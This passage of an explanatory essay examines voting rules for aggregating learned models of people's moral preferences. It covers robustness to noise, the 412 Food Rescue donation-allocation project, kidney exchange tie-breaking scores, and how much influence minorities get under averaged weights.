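If x leads by 2s points, y can catch up only if x loses at least s or y gains at least s. The chance of a mistake is therefore at most twice this limit. When the expression in the outer brackets is below 1, raising it to the power n makes it tiny for large n.

The required lead depends heavily on the noise. For 100 voters and φ = ½, the limit becomes useful at a lead of about 13 places. For φ = 0.7, it becomes useful at about 33 places, and the largest possible lead among 40 alternatives is 39. At the accuracy of the food models, the proof therefore guarantees very little for an election of this size. It does show how the required lead grows with κ, and that the lead need not grow with the number of voters or alternatives.

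However many voters there are, noise can reverse a narrow lead because it shifts some alternatives more than others. An error can only push a voter's first choice down. With 40 alternatives and φ = 0.7, it falls by 2.3 places on average, while an alternative in the middle is about as likely to rise as to fall. Suppose that half the voters rank x first, the other half rank it 22nd, and everyone ranks y 12th. The average place of x is 11.5, so it narrowly beats y. On the predicted ballots, x falls to about 12.7 and y only to about 12.2, so with a million voters y would be practically certain to win.

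### How a clear majority can flip

Kahng and colleagues contrast the Borda count with pairwise-majority consistent rules. If a majority prefers one alternative in every pair and these preferences form no cycle, they give a ranking of all the alternatives, and a pairwise-majority consistent rule must return that ranking. Two examples are Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs in total.

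Their Theorem 2 states that no such rule is robust to Mallows noise. For any φ strictly between 0 and 1 and three or more alternatives, a large enough electorate can have clear majorities that form no cycle, but the predicted ballots will almost certainly produce a different majority order.

The construction uses two groups of voters who disagree about one alternative. Suppose that 105 voters rank Wall over Athlete over Couple, and 84 rank Athlete over Couple over Wall. With φ = ½, the expected numbers on the predicted ballots are as follows:

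| Comparison | True ballots | Predicted ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Wall against Athlete | 105 to 84 | 90 to 99 |
| Wall against Couple | 105 to 84 | 108 to 81 |
| Athlete against Couple | 189 to 0 | 126 to 63 |

The majority order changes from Wall, Athlete, Couple to Athlete, Wall, Couple. The first group ranks Wall directly above Athlete, so the noise reverses that pair on a third of the group's ballots, and Wall loses 35 votes. The second group ranks the two at opposite ends, so the noise reverses them less often, and Wall gains only 20 votes.

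The majority between Wall and Athlete flips about 77 percent of the time with 189 voters and about 99 percent of the time with 1,890, so a larger electorate makes the error more likely. The full proof must also show that the predicted majorities form no cycle, because a majority-consistent rule may return any ranking if there is a cycle.

Much larger majorities can flip when there are more alternatives. With 40 alternatives and φ = 0.7, a predicted ballot puts two neighbouring alternatives in the right order only 59 percent of the time. If 84 percent of voters rank x first and y second, and everyone else ranks y first and x last, fewer than half of the predicted ballots will rank x above y.

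The Borda count gives a more stable result in the election with 189 voters. On the true ballots, Athlete gets 273 points, Wall 210 and Couple 84. On the predicted ballots, the expected scores are 225 for Athlete, 198 for Wall and 144 for Couple, so the ranking is the same. Wall scores higher than Athlete only about 6 percent of the time.

But the Borda count puts Athlete first even on the true ballots, although a majority of the voters prefer Wall. The test compares each rule only with its own result on the true ballots. If the majority should decide, both kinds of rule usually choose the wrong victim here, one because of the noise and the other by design. Robustness is therefore a reason to use the Borda count only if its result on the true ballots is also acceptable.

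### Simulated elections

To test smaller leads, Kahng and colleagues simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. They drew the true rankings from one or two camps, where the second camp's typical ranking was the reverse of the first's. The first camp's expected share of the voters was 100, 70 or 50 percent. They then repeatedly added Mallows noise, with φ from 0.1 to 0.9, and recorded how often the Borda count reversed each pair of alternatives.

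With a single camp and φ up to 0.3, there were no reversals. Judging by the scales of the published charts, the highest error rates were just under 1 percent at φ = 0.4, about 10 percent at 0.5, a little over a third at 0.7 and about half at 0.9. In all the simulations, error rates fell quickly as the lead grew. With two equal camps, the highest rate was already about 40 percent at φ = 0.4. Opposed camps pull every alternative's average towards the middle, which leaves many pairs with very small leads.

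These simulations tested no rule other than the Borda count. They don't show how often Copeland's or Kemeny's rule would have failed on the same ballots, and Theorem 2 only shows that they fail on some. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, provides a comparison with a different kind of error. He assumed that every ranking is equally likely and replaced some ballots with random ones. With three alternatives, the winner changed this often:

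| Rule | Each ballot replaced with probability 1% | Each ballot replaced with probability 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% |
| Borda count | 6.6% | 21.4% |
| Kemeny's rule | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Copeland's rule | 11.7% | 24.3% |

Copeland's rule did worst, as expected from Theorem 2, but Kemeny's rule did almost as well as the Borda count. One reason is that random replacement shrinks every majority margin by the same expected proportion, so it does not tend to reverse a clear majority. The failure in the election with 189 voters depends on errors being more common between neighbours.

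Plurality was at least as stable as the Borda count at both rates. Heilman conjectures that the Borda count is the most stable rule among those under which an alternative that loses every pairwise comparison can never win. Without that condition, plurality would be the most stable rule if a well-known conjecture is true. A designer who chooses the Borda count for its stability therefore also needs a reason to reject plurality, which ignores everything on a ballot below first place.

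### When the models err alike

Kahng and colleagues assume that errors in predicting one voter's choices are independent of errors in predicting another's. But models that use the same features and learning method can make the same mistakes, and adding voters does not remove these errors.

Such errors can harm the Borda count more than a majority vote. Suppose that all 100 voters rank recipient a first and recipient b fourth out of 40. Ten of them are volunteers whose answers happened to leave the same weight undetermined, and their models all put a last. On each of the other 90 ballots, a leads b by 3 points, or 270 in total. On each of the ten wrong ballots, a trails b by 37 points, or 370 in total. The Borda count therefore ranks b above a, although all 100 voters prefer a and the predicted ballots still favour a by 90 to 10. The Borda count uses the distances between places, which protects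 it against many small errors but makes it sensitive to a large error shared by a small group. Majority rules would also fail if the error affected most of the voters.

A study of a related task, predicting votes in elections, found similar errors. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two language models predict how respondents to a large American survey had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections from each respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, both models predicted about 85 percent of individual votes correctly, and their predictions of the Democratic share of the whole electorate were off by at most 3.1 points. But one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, put the Democratic share among men 10.6 points too low, and its predicted gap between men and women was more than three times the true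 size.

Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer did not help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of respondents. Qi and colleagues had more success when they changed the information given to the models. Leaving out gender reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42 percent with Claude and 22 percent with the other model, Llama 3.1. But leaving out race raised the average error across racial groups by over 40 percent with both models, so removing sensitive attributes does not always reduce error.

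These models predicted votes from general descriptions of people, which encourages stereotyping. The food models should be less prone to this because they learned from each voter's own answers. They may still share errors when people's reasoning doesn't fit a weighted sum, or when a group of voters has answered too few questions of a certain kind.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyses committees that accept or reject proposals. If members' errors are correlated both for good proposals and for bad ones, any rule that uses only their votes leaves some risk of a wrong decision, however large the committee. Better models can help even when adding voters does not. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) simulated learned delegates who vote for absent people. The number of voters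 had little effect on how closely the outcomes matched those without delegates, but more rounds of voting, which gave the delegates more training data, brought the outcomes closer.

### Choosing the rule that gives consistent results

A designer who doubts the Mallows model could use the ballots to choose between voting rules. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose dividing the voters at random into two groups and applying each candidate rule to both. After many splits, the designer adopts the rule whose two rankings disagree least on average. A pair of alternatives ranked in opposite orders counts as one disagreement, and a tie counts as half, so a rule cannot do well by declaring everything tied.

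When Berker and colleagues generated ballots by adding Mallows noise to one true ranking, Kemeny's rule was the most consistent. This is compatible with Theorem 2 because the settings differ. If everyone has the same true ranking, any two alternatives are equally far apart for everyone, and most ballots still put each pair in the right order. The flip in Theorem 2 requires groups that place the same two alternatives at different distances from each other.

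The best rule varied across real datasets. When more than 1,600 reviewers in each of two rounds ranked proposals for a radio telescope in Chile, the Borda count was close to the best rule in both rounds. Kemeny's rule was clearly worse, though the time limit on its calculations may have hurt its results. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave both halves of the electorate the same ranking in every split, but it was not always the same rule.

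This method measures how much the result depends on which voters took part. It can't detect an error that all the models share, because the same error appears in both halves and makes them agree. A more direct check in a virtual democracy would be to ask some voters to rank the real alternatives in a sample of decisions and see which rule gives the same result on their answers as on the models' predictions.

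Choosing the rule from the ballots can also violate monotonicity. If some voters move an alternative up, the most consistent rule may change, and the new rule may rank that alternative lower than the old one did. Berker and colleagues found that such cases are rare. They also proved that the problem affects every method of choosing rules that treats voters equally and responds symmetrically when all ballots are reversed. A food bank could avoid the problem by choosing a rule once, from past decisions, and keeping it.

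### Choosing the rule that protects welfare

Choosing the wrong winner matters less if the voters would be almost as happy with it. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, therefore judge a rule by how much welfare it can lose. Each voter gives each alternative a value between 0 and 1 and casts a ballot drawn at random from a Plackett-Luce model based on these values. A rule's distortion is the total value of the best alternative divided by that of the winner, in the worst case for a very large electorate. A distortion of 5 means that the winner has at least a fifth of the best possible total.

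In this model, a voter whose values for two alternatives differ by g ranks them in the right order with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λg)), where a higher λ means less noise. The Borda count and Copeland's rule have the same upper limit on distortion:

λ(1 + e^(−λ))/(1 − e^(−λ)).

For λ = 5, this is about 5.1. A voter with a gap of 0.2 then gets the order right 73 percent of the time, and a voter with the largest possible gap does more than 99 percent of the time. The limit does not depend on the number of alternatives.

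Plurality can do much worse because similar alternatives split its votes. Suppose there are 40 alternatives and λ is 5. Five percent of voters give one alternative a value of 1 and the rest 0. The other 95 percent give that alternative 0 and each of the remaining 39 a value of 1. The minority's favourite gets about 4 percent of first places, and each of the others gets about 2.5 percent. Plurality therefore picks the minority's favourite, which has only a nineteenth of the total value of any other alternative. This is a reason to prefer the Borda count to plurality that does not follow from robustness alone.

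These results depend on the assumption that voting is noisy. In the older version of the theory, where voters always rank alternatives exactly by value, plurality has the best guarantee of any non-random rule, and the Borda count and Copeland's rule have unbounded distortion. Alipour and Goyal argue that noisy voting is more realistic, but they point out a weakness in their measure. Distortion is a ratio, while voters in the model respond to differences in value. If nearly everyone values one alternative at 0.01 and another at 0.001, the ratio is 10, although the voters can hardly tell the two apart.

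If distance on the ballot reflects strength of preference, the error that flipped the majority raised the voters' total welfare. The 105 voters who lost their preferred result had ranked Wall directly above Athlete, while the 84 who gained had ranked Athlete first and Wall last. Copeland's rule can therefore reverse a clear majority because of noise and still have the same welfare guarantee as the Borda count.

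## Trials with food donations and kidney exchange

Outside driving, researchers have tried using learned moral judgments to decide which organisation should receive a food donation and which patients should receive a kidney from a living donor. Neither decision has to be made in a split second, so a designer has time to question the voters at length, consult every voter's model and have a person check the result. The food project did all three, while the kidney study used short online surveys and a single set of scores.

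### The voters at 412 Food Rescue

Kahng and colleagues developed virtual democracy with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit. Shops and caterers call it when they have food about to expire, a dispatcher picks a recipient, and a volunteer drives the food there. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) report in *WeBuildAI* how the same research group built the voting system with the organisation over a year. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations and often chose convenient recipients, so 20 percent of the recipient organisations received 70 percent of the donations.

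The voters were the three employees who oversee the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. A married couple who answered together counted as one of the six volunteers. All the voters except the employees had replied to an email from 412 Food Rescue. Fifteen voters finished every session, and the other eight took part only in the early ones.

The people who eat the donated food had no vote, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. All but one member of the group were white.

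### Two models of each voter

Voters compared possible recipients by travel time, number of clients, weeks since the last donation and number of donations in the past three months. They also saw the poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood, and whether the donation was a common type, such as bread, or a rarer one, such as meat. The researchers took these factors from earlier interviews with people affected by the organisation's decisions. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have hinted at the clients' race, gender or age.

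In the first session, each voter answered 40 to 50 random pairwise comparisons while thinking aloud, and software fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to the answers, as in the 2018 system. In the second session, voters wrote a scoring rule by hand that gave points to each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the learned model, often because writing the rule had changed their minds. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided size should not matter.

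Finally, voters saw how both models had done on 50 new comparisons and, without knowing which was which, chose the one that represented them better. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

The same person could express different opinions when writing a rule and when comparing options. One employee's written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her answers to the comparisons favoured short trips because the questions reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model learned from her answers, which she thought was more realistic. A man from a recipient organisation chose his written rule, even though it predicted only 76 percent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 percent. He believed that policy should come from principles, not case-by-case reactions.

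Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the food models at about 90 percent, but the individual results in *WeBuildAI* are lower. On the 50 new comparisons, the learned models of 14 voters were right 56 to 94 percent of the time, averaging 83 percent, and only half of them reached 90 percent. The written rules averaged 78 percent. Kahng and colleagues use a formula based on accuracy to choose the noise parameter φ in their robustness argument. An accuracy of 83 percent gives a φ of about 0.78 instead of 0.71, so the Borda count would need a larger lead to be safe. Some of the errors must come from the voters, since people do not always give the same answer when asked the same moral question twice.

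The model used a weighted sum of features, so it could not represent many voters' preference for medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. The researchers tried adding the square of each feature to allow for this preference, but accuracy fell slightly because there were more weights to estimate from the same few answers. They kept the plain weighted sum, which was also the easiest model to explain to voters.

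### Unequal votes

The Borda count combines the models' rankings. All but one of the voters thought that voting power should depend on a group's role rather than be equal. On average, they proposed giving 46 percent to the employees, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. They gave the employees the most because they know the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave the least to donors, who have no part in the process once the food leaves their doors.

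The system weights votes by copying ballots. The three employees share 46 votes out of 100, so each has about 15, while a voter from a recipient organisation has 3 and a donor fewer than 2. This violates anonymity, because the result could change if an employee and a donor exchanged ballots. It also gives the employees great power when they agree. Suppose all three rank one food pantry ten places above another, and the other 20 voters all rank the second pantry eight places above the first. The first pantry leads by 460 points on the employees' ballots and trails by 432 on the rest, so the employees' choice wins.

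The system leaves the final decision to the dispatcher. It shows the twelve highest-ranked organisations, each with its average rank in every group, its notable features, and its Borda score next to the highest score possible. Seven participants asked to see each group's first choice as well, because the twelve often included none of them. The Borda count tends to leave out first choices because it favours organisations that everyone ranks fairly high over those that one group ranks first.

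Participants generally liked the Borda count, and several called it democratic even though the researchers had avoided that word when explaining it. But they had no other rule to compare it with, and three said they found it hard to think of an alternative.

### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the 23 voters' models on 1,760 donations that 412 Food Rescue had placed between March and August 2018, and compared the system's first choices with the dispatchers' decisions. The dispatchers had sent nothing to 103 of the 380 eligible organisations in the database, although some had joined only during those months.

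| | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where the food went | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations to 100 if one receives them all. The less favoured half of the organisations got about 5 percent of the donations when dispatchers allocated them and about 20 percent when the voting system did. The system also sent more food to poor neighbourhoods without making drives longer. Longer drives had been the dispatchers' organisation's main worry about a more even distribution.

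This test only replayed donations in a simulation. The simulation accounted for opening hours and accepted types of food, but otherwise assumed that every organisation was available. A dispatcher needs someone to answer the phone and accept the donation, which may partly explain the dispatchers' longer drives and narrower choice of organisations.

The comparison also does not show how much of the improvement is due to voting. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, a more equal distribution than the voting system produced. Two of the features record how recently and how often an organisation has received food, so any rule that favours neglected organisations will spread donations out. Lee and colleagues did not test such a rule, or a single employee's model, on the same donations. If one dispatcher's model, applied consistently, had done as well, the improvement would be due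 to consistency rather than voting.

Psomas, who also co-wrote *WeBuildAI*, later worked with a programme in Indiana that redirects rejected truckloads of food to food banks. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) presents a simple algorithm for the programme. It considers only the food bank closest to the driver's starting point and the one closest to the driver's destination, and picks whichever has so far received less food per person served. The paper proves that no driver travels more than three times the shortest route that passes a food bank, and that over time people served by different food banks receive nearly equal amounts. In simulations for Indiana, drivers went only 12 percent out of their way on average.

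That rule needs no voters, but its designers had to choose equal food per person as the goal. 412 Food Rescue used a vote because its staff did not know how to balance need against distance. The vote produced a balance, but the replay cannot show whether it is the right one, because nobody knows what the right balance is.

### What participants said about fairness and trust

All the participants said in interviews that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Eight came to see 412 Food Rescue more favourably, some because they had learned how hard the choices are.

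The employees also learned from their models that some of them preferred mid-sized recipients and others preferred large ones. The volunteers' models showed that only some volunteers care most about short drives, though the employees had assumed this of volunteers in general.

Knowing how others vote can also lower trust. One volunteer saw that the employees gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the organisation less. She also wondered whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had.

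Nearly all the participants wanted a human dispatcher to keep control of the final decision. An employee gave the example of an organisation that loves peaches because it bakes peach pies, a preference that none of the model's features record.

These interviews are weak evidence that the system would seem fair to the people it governs. The participants were volunteers who had spent hours with the researchers, and their interviewers had built the system. One donor said he trusted the algorithm because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A recipient organisation that had no part in the process, and received less food afterwards, might judge the system differently.

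### Scoring kidney patients

Kidney exchange is for patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Two patients can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient. Longer cycles also work, and exchanges use algorithms to search for the best set of swaps. Many exchanges already use weights chosen by a committee to give some patients priority. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues estimated such weights from the judgments of ordinary people. They first presented this work in 2018.

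The researchers began by asking 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which attributes of patients should count and which should not. The three most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Eighty workers named age, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. The researchers then gave each attribute two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Combining these values produced eight types of patient.

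Another 289 workers then compared all 28 pairs of types, which gave 8,092 answers. To turn these into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, the version of Plackett-Luce for two alternatives. It gives each type i a score p_i and assumes that people choose i over j with probability

p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

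| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

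The algorithm uses these scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. It then searches the matchings of that size for the one with the highest total score.

Suppose three patient-donor pairs are waiting. The first has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B. The other two each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so only two patients will receive a kidney. The usual algorithm may choose either swap, depending on details of the software. Suppose the second and third patients both drink little, but the second is 30 and has had skin cancer, while the third is 70 and healthy. Their scores are 0.236 and 0.070. The first patient adds the same amount to the total for either swap, so the swap with the second pair has the higher total and the second patient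 gets the kidney.

If one matching saves three patients and another saves two, the algorithm always picks the one that saves three, even if those three are elderly heavy drinkers with cancer and the other matching includes a healthy 30-year-old. Freedman and colleagues never asked whether two patients of one type should come before three of another, so they did not let the scores decide such cases.

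### Why this is not a vote

The researchers pooled the answers of all 289 workers and fitted one score per patient type. The kidney exchange algorithm chooses a matching by adding up these fixed scores, without modeling individual voters, predicting their ballots or applying a voting rule. A minority that would put elderly patients first affects the scores, but its preference can't be identified from them.

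The scores put the eight types in the same order as a Borda count would. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores always make each type's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Workers compared each type with each of the other seven 289 times, so a type with a higher score must have won more often. If a worker's 28 answers form a consistent ranking, the number of comparisons a type won with that worker equals its Borda points. One can therefore read the order in the table as the result of a Borda election among the workers, held once for the eight types of patient rather than repeated for each decision.

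This order was enough to break the tie among the three pairs. The sizes of the scores matter only when the tied matchings differ by more than one patient, and Freedman and colleagues are less sure what the sizes mean.

### Whether a 90 percent preference means nine times the value

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people choose one patient over another 90 percent of the time, the first patient's score is nine times the second's. Noothigattu and colleagues warned against interpreting this to mean that the first patient is nine times as valuable to society. The score measures how often people agree on a choice, and they can agree almost unanimously even when the difference between patients is slight. If two patients were identical except that one would live a month longer, nearly everyone might choose that one, and the model would give them very different scores.

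Freedman and colleagues accept that saving a patient of the top type is not four times as important as saving one of the second type, even though the top type scores more than four times as high. In reply, they replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and reran their simulated exchange. The share of each type that received a kidney hardly changed, and other numbers in the same order gave similar results.

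The reply works for the overall rates, but individual patients could still lose out. Suppose one matching saves a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, and another of the same size saves two patients of the second type. Under the original scores, the first matching totals 1.003 and the second 0.472. With equal steps, the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, so the second matching is chosen instead. Such cases were apparently rare or cancelled out in the simulations. They would be more common if an exchange used the scores to trade off the number of transplants against who receives them, which Freedman and colleagues rule out.

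Breaking ties can also have large effects. In 20 simulations of five years each, both the usual algorithm and the new one matched about 62 percent of the pairs. The usual algorithm matched every kind of patient at about that rate, while the new one matched the top-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, where the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. For an elderly heavy drinker with type O blood, a tie-breaker could greatly reduce the chance of a transplant.

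### What organisations have used

Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They say that age would need more than two values, that the people making the judgments should have medical advice, for example on the outlook after skin cancer, and that patients, donors and hospital staff should take part. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up that draws on survey data from the same group at Duke University, also used a simulated exchange.

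The food system came closer to use. The researchers built its interface into 412 Food Rescue's existing software and said a field trial was their next step. A table in *The Right to AI* (2025) still lists the project's outcome as "Prototype participatory algorithms". In the lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026), Procaccia, a co-author of both the 2018 system and *WeBuildAI*, gives only the results on past donations.

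412 Food Rescue now uses a tool called Suggested Nonprofits to rank recipients. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes the tool and credits research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of *WeBuildAI*. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, and moves the others up the list if they are close to the donor or have not received food for a while. The description does not mention votes or models of voters. Food Rescue Hero reports that in the first months after the tool became widely available, more food went to organisations that had previously received little. The organisation therefore seems to have achieved some of the more even distribution found in the replay, using a ranking that the developers wrote themselves.

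The tool's ranking does not yet use data on food insecurity, because these data are missing for some of the areas the platform serves. It therefore relies on distance and time since the last donation, the two factors that the employees' models weighted most heavily. Recipients, volunteers and donors had given poverty, income and food access about as much weight as distance.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the 2018 system on dilemmas from the website, not in a vehicle. Neither the 2019 paper by Kahng and colleagues nor Procaccia's lecture, both by people who built the system, mentions a vehicle that uses it. A car would also have trouble supplying the system's inputs, because it would have to determine from its sensors, in a split second, whether a pedestrian is a doctor, an executive or pregnant.

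### Stakeholders or the public as voters

The time and effort required of participants varied widely across the three projects. People who completed the food donation project attended four or five sessions, most of them an hour or longer, and could inspect and reject the model that would vote on their behalf. Workers in the kidney exchange study were paid one dollar and took seven minutes on average to answer 28 questions, while the typical Moral Machine visitor answered 13.

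Time and experience should produce better votes, especially on questions that depend on facts outsiders don't know, such as whether volunteers will drive for 40 minutes. But experience doesn't help equally with every part of a moral judgment. Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps anyone decide how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

Stakeholders also have their own interests. A volunteer gains from short trips, and a large food pantry gains if the models favour large organisations. Lee and colleagues assume that voters choose what they think is best for society, not for themselves, but no one can confirm this from the answers alone. The workers in the kidney study and the website visitors mostly have nothing to gain from their answers, which makes them more impartial but also gives them less reason to answer carefully.

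Whether the food project chose the right voters depends on the purpose of the vote. Giving 46 percent of the votes to the three people who know the most makes sense if the aim is to find the best allocation. But clients, who had no votes, have the strongest claim if the aim is to give the people affected a fair say. The organisations that represented them had 24 percent. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in a later version.

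Almost everyone is a stakeholder in car crashes, because anyone may be a passenger or a pedestrian. Polling stakeholders is therefore largely the same as polling the public, but a designer must still choose between many hasty voters and fewer careful ones. A designer could draw 1,000 road users at random and question each for several hours, as the food project did with its participants. If the public were split 55 to 45 on a dilemma, the majority in a sample of that size would match the public's more than 99 times in 100. The Moral Machine's 1.3 million visitors give a far more precise figure, but it describes the people who chose to visit the website rather than the public.

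## How much say minorities get from an averaged rule

People who do get a vote may still have little effect on the result. The 2018 system applies the same averaged weights to every dilemma, so a group that loses one decision will probably lose every similar one. In 2023, Feffer and colleagues studied how often a minority wins under such a rule. Their model has two groups, everyone in a group has the same weight vector, and all voters report their preferences truthfully. (They also studied voters who misreport.) They measured influence by contested pairs, meaning pairs of alternatives that the two groups rank in opposite order. The minority wins a smaller share of these pairs than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

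### How often two voters agree

Suppose a hospital must decide which of two patients receives a kidney, and it describes each patient by two features, youth and time spent waiting. Ignoring random noise, a voter who gives these features weights β prefers patient a to patient b if β·a is greater than β·b, or equivalently if β·(a − b) is positive. Only the difference between the patients matters, so we can draw it as a single arrow, z = a − b. The voter prefers a when the angle between z and β is less than 90 degrees, and b when it is more.

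The directions of z for which the voter prefers a therefore form a half-circle centred on β. For a second voter, whose weight vector is at an angle φ to the first, they form the same half-circle turned by φ. The two half-circles overlap in a wedge of 180 − φ degrees, where both voters prefer a. In the opposite wedge, which is the same size, both prefer b. If z is equally likely to point in any direction, the two voters agree on a share of pairs equal to

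(π − φ)/π,

with φ in radians. Voters with the same weights agree on every pair, and voters with opposite weights agree on none. At 90 degrees they agree on half, as often as if one of them tossed a coin.

The formula stays the same with 23 features, because only the part of z in the plane of the two weight vectors affects either voter's choice, and that part also points in every direction equally often. The formula does require the alternatives to come from a spherically symmetric distribution, meaning that an alternative's probability depends only on its distance from the origin. Independent, normally distributed features with mean zero and equal variances satisfy this.

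### A minority of 30 percent

Suppose 70 percent of voters care only about youth, so their weights for youth and waiting time are (1, 0). The other 30 percent mainly favor patients who have waited long and, less strongly, older patients, so their weights are (−0.5, 0.87). Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is 120 degrees.

The average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−0.5, 0.87), or (0.55, 0.26), which is about 25 degrees from the majority's vector. By the formula, the averaged weights give a different result from the majority's on 25/180 of all pairs, or 14 percent. The minority wins all of these, because whenever both groups prefer a to b, the average also scores a higher. The two groups disagree with each other on 120/180 of all pairs, or 67 percent. The minority therefore wins 14 of every 67 contested pairs, or about 21 percent, which is also the ratio of the two angles, 25/120.

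The table repeats the calculation for other angles, still with groups of 70 and 30 percent.

| Angle between the groups | Share of all pairs that are contested | Share of contested pairs the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority's influence falls because its weight vector points increasingly against the majority's. Adding the minority's vector turns the average towards the minority when the angle between the two groups' vectors is small, but mostly shortens the average when the angle is large. Shortening a weight vector doesn't change which alternative scores higher. When the groups are exactly opposed, the average is 0.4 times the majority's vector and ranks every pair as the majority does. Even a minority of 49 percent would have no influence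 on the rankings in that case.

With these group sizes, the average is at most 25.4 degrees from the majority's vector, whatever the minority wants. (The sine of the largest possible angle is 0.3/0.7.) The averaged rule therefore matches the majority's preference on at least 86 percent of all pairs.

These figures assume that both groups' vectors have the same length. The 2018 system by Noothigattu and colleagues averages raw weights, so voters who answer more consistently have more influence because their vectors are longer. If the minority's vector were twice as long as the majority's, the average would lie 52 degrees from the majority's vector, and the minority would win 44 percent of contested pairs. If the majority's were twice as long, the minority would win only 10 percent. When the groups are exactly opposed, one group still wins every contested pair, but it would be the minority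 if its vector were three times as long as the majority's.

The title of the 2023 paper asks whether the system is a tyranny of the majority. An ordinary majority vote is harsher on the minority. If each voter cast one ballot on each pair, the 70 percent would win every contested pair at any angle. Averaging does better for the minority because it counts strength of preference. In the example, the minority wins the pairs where its score gap is more than 7/3 times the majority's.

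Giving the minority a proportional share makes sense if the vote is meant to give people a fair say, but not if it is meant to find correct answers. The argument for it is stronger for a rule that will decide thousands of cases than for a single election, because a group that loses one decision may win a later one, but only if the rule allows it.

### Splitting the angle

In 2026, Baharav and colleagues proposed the angular mean, which minimises the average squared angle to the voters' vectors. The ordinary mean of vectors of length 1 points in the direction that minimises the average squared straight-line distance instead. For two groups less than 180 degrees apart, the angular mean divides the angle between them in proportion to their sizes. In the kidney example, it lies x degrees from the majority, where x minimises 0.7x² + 0.3(120 − x)². This gives x = 0.3 × 120 = 36, so the minority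 wins 36/120 of contested pairs, or exactly 30 percent. The result is also 30 percent for every other angle in the table that is less than 180 degrees.

The minority has a say only because the angles are squared. Without squaring, the sum would be 0.7x + 0.3(120 − x), which is smallest at x = 0, where the majority decides everything. Squaring makes one large angle add more to the sum than several small ones with the same total, so the minimum shifts some distance towards the minority.

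The angular mean's weights in this example are (0.81, 0.59). If the first patient is one unit younger and the second has waited two units longer, the majority prefers the first by 1 and the minority prefers the second by 2.23. The first patient scores 0.03 higher under the averaged weights, but the second scores 0.37 higher under the angular mean. The angular mean has the same direction as an ordinary average would if the minority made up 37 percent of voters instead of 30.

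This correction grows with the angle. At 170 degrees, the angular mean gives a minority of 30 percent almost as much influence as if it were half of the population, so the parts on which the groups disagree nearly cancel and the result depends mostly on what they share. Suppose the majority's weights are (1, 0.09) and the minority's are (−1, 0.09), where the second weight is for waiting time. The angular mean is (0.56, 0.83), which makes waiting time the most important feature, although neither group considers it important. One could defend this as a compromise based on what both groups value.

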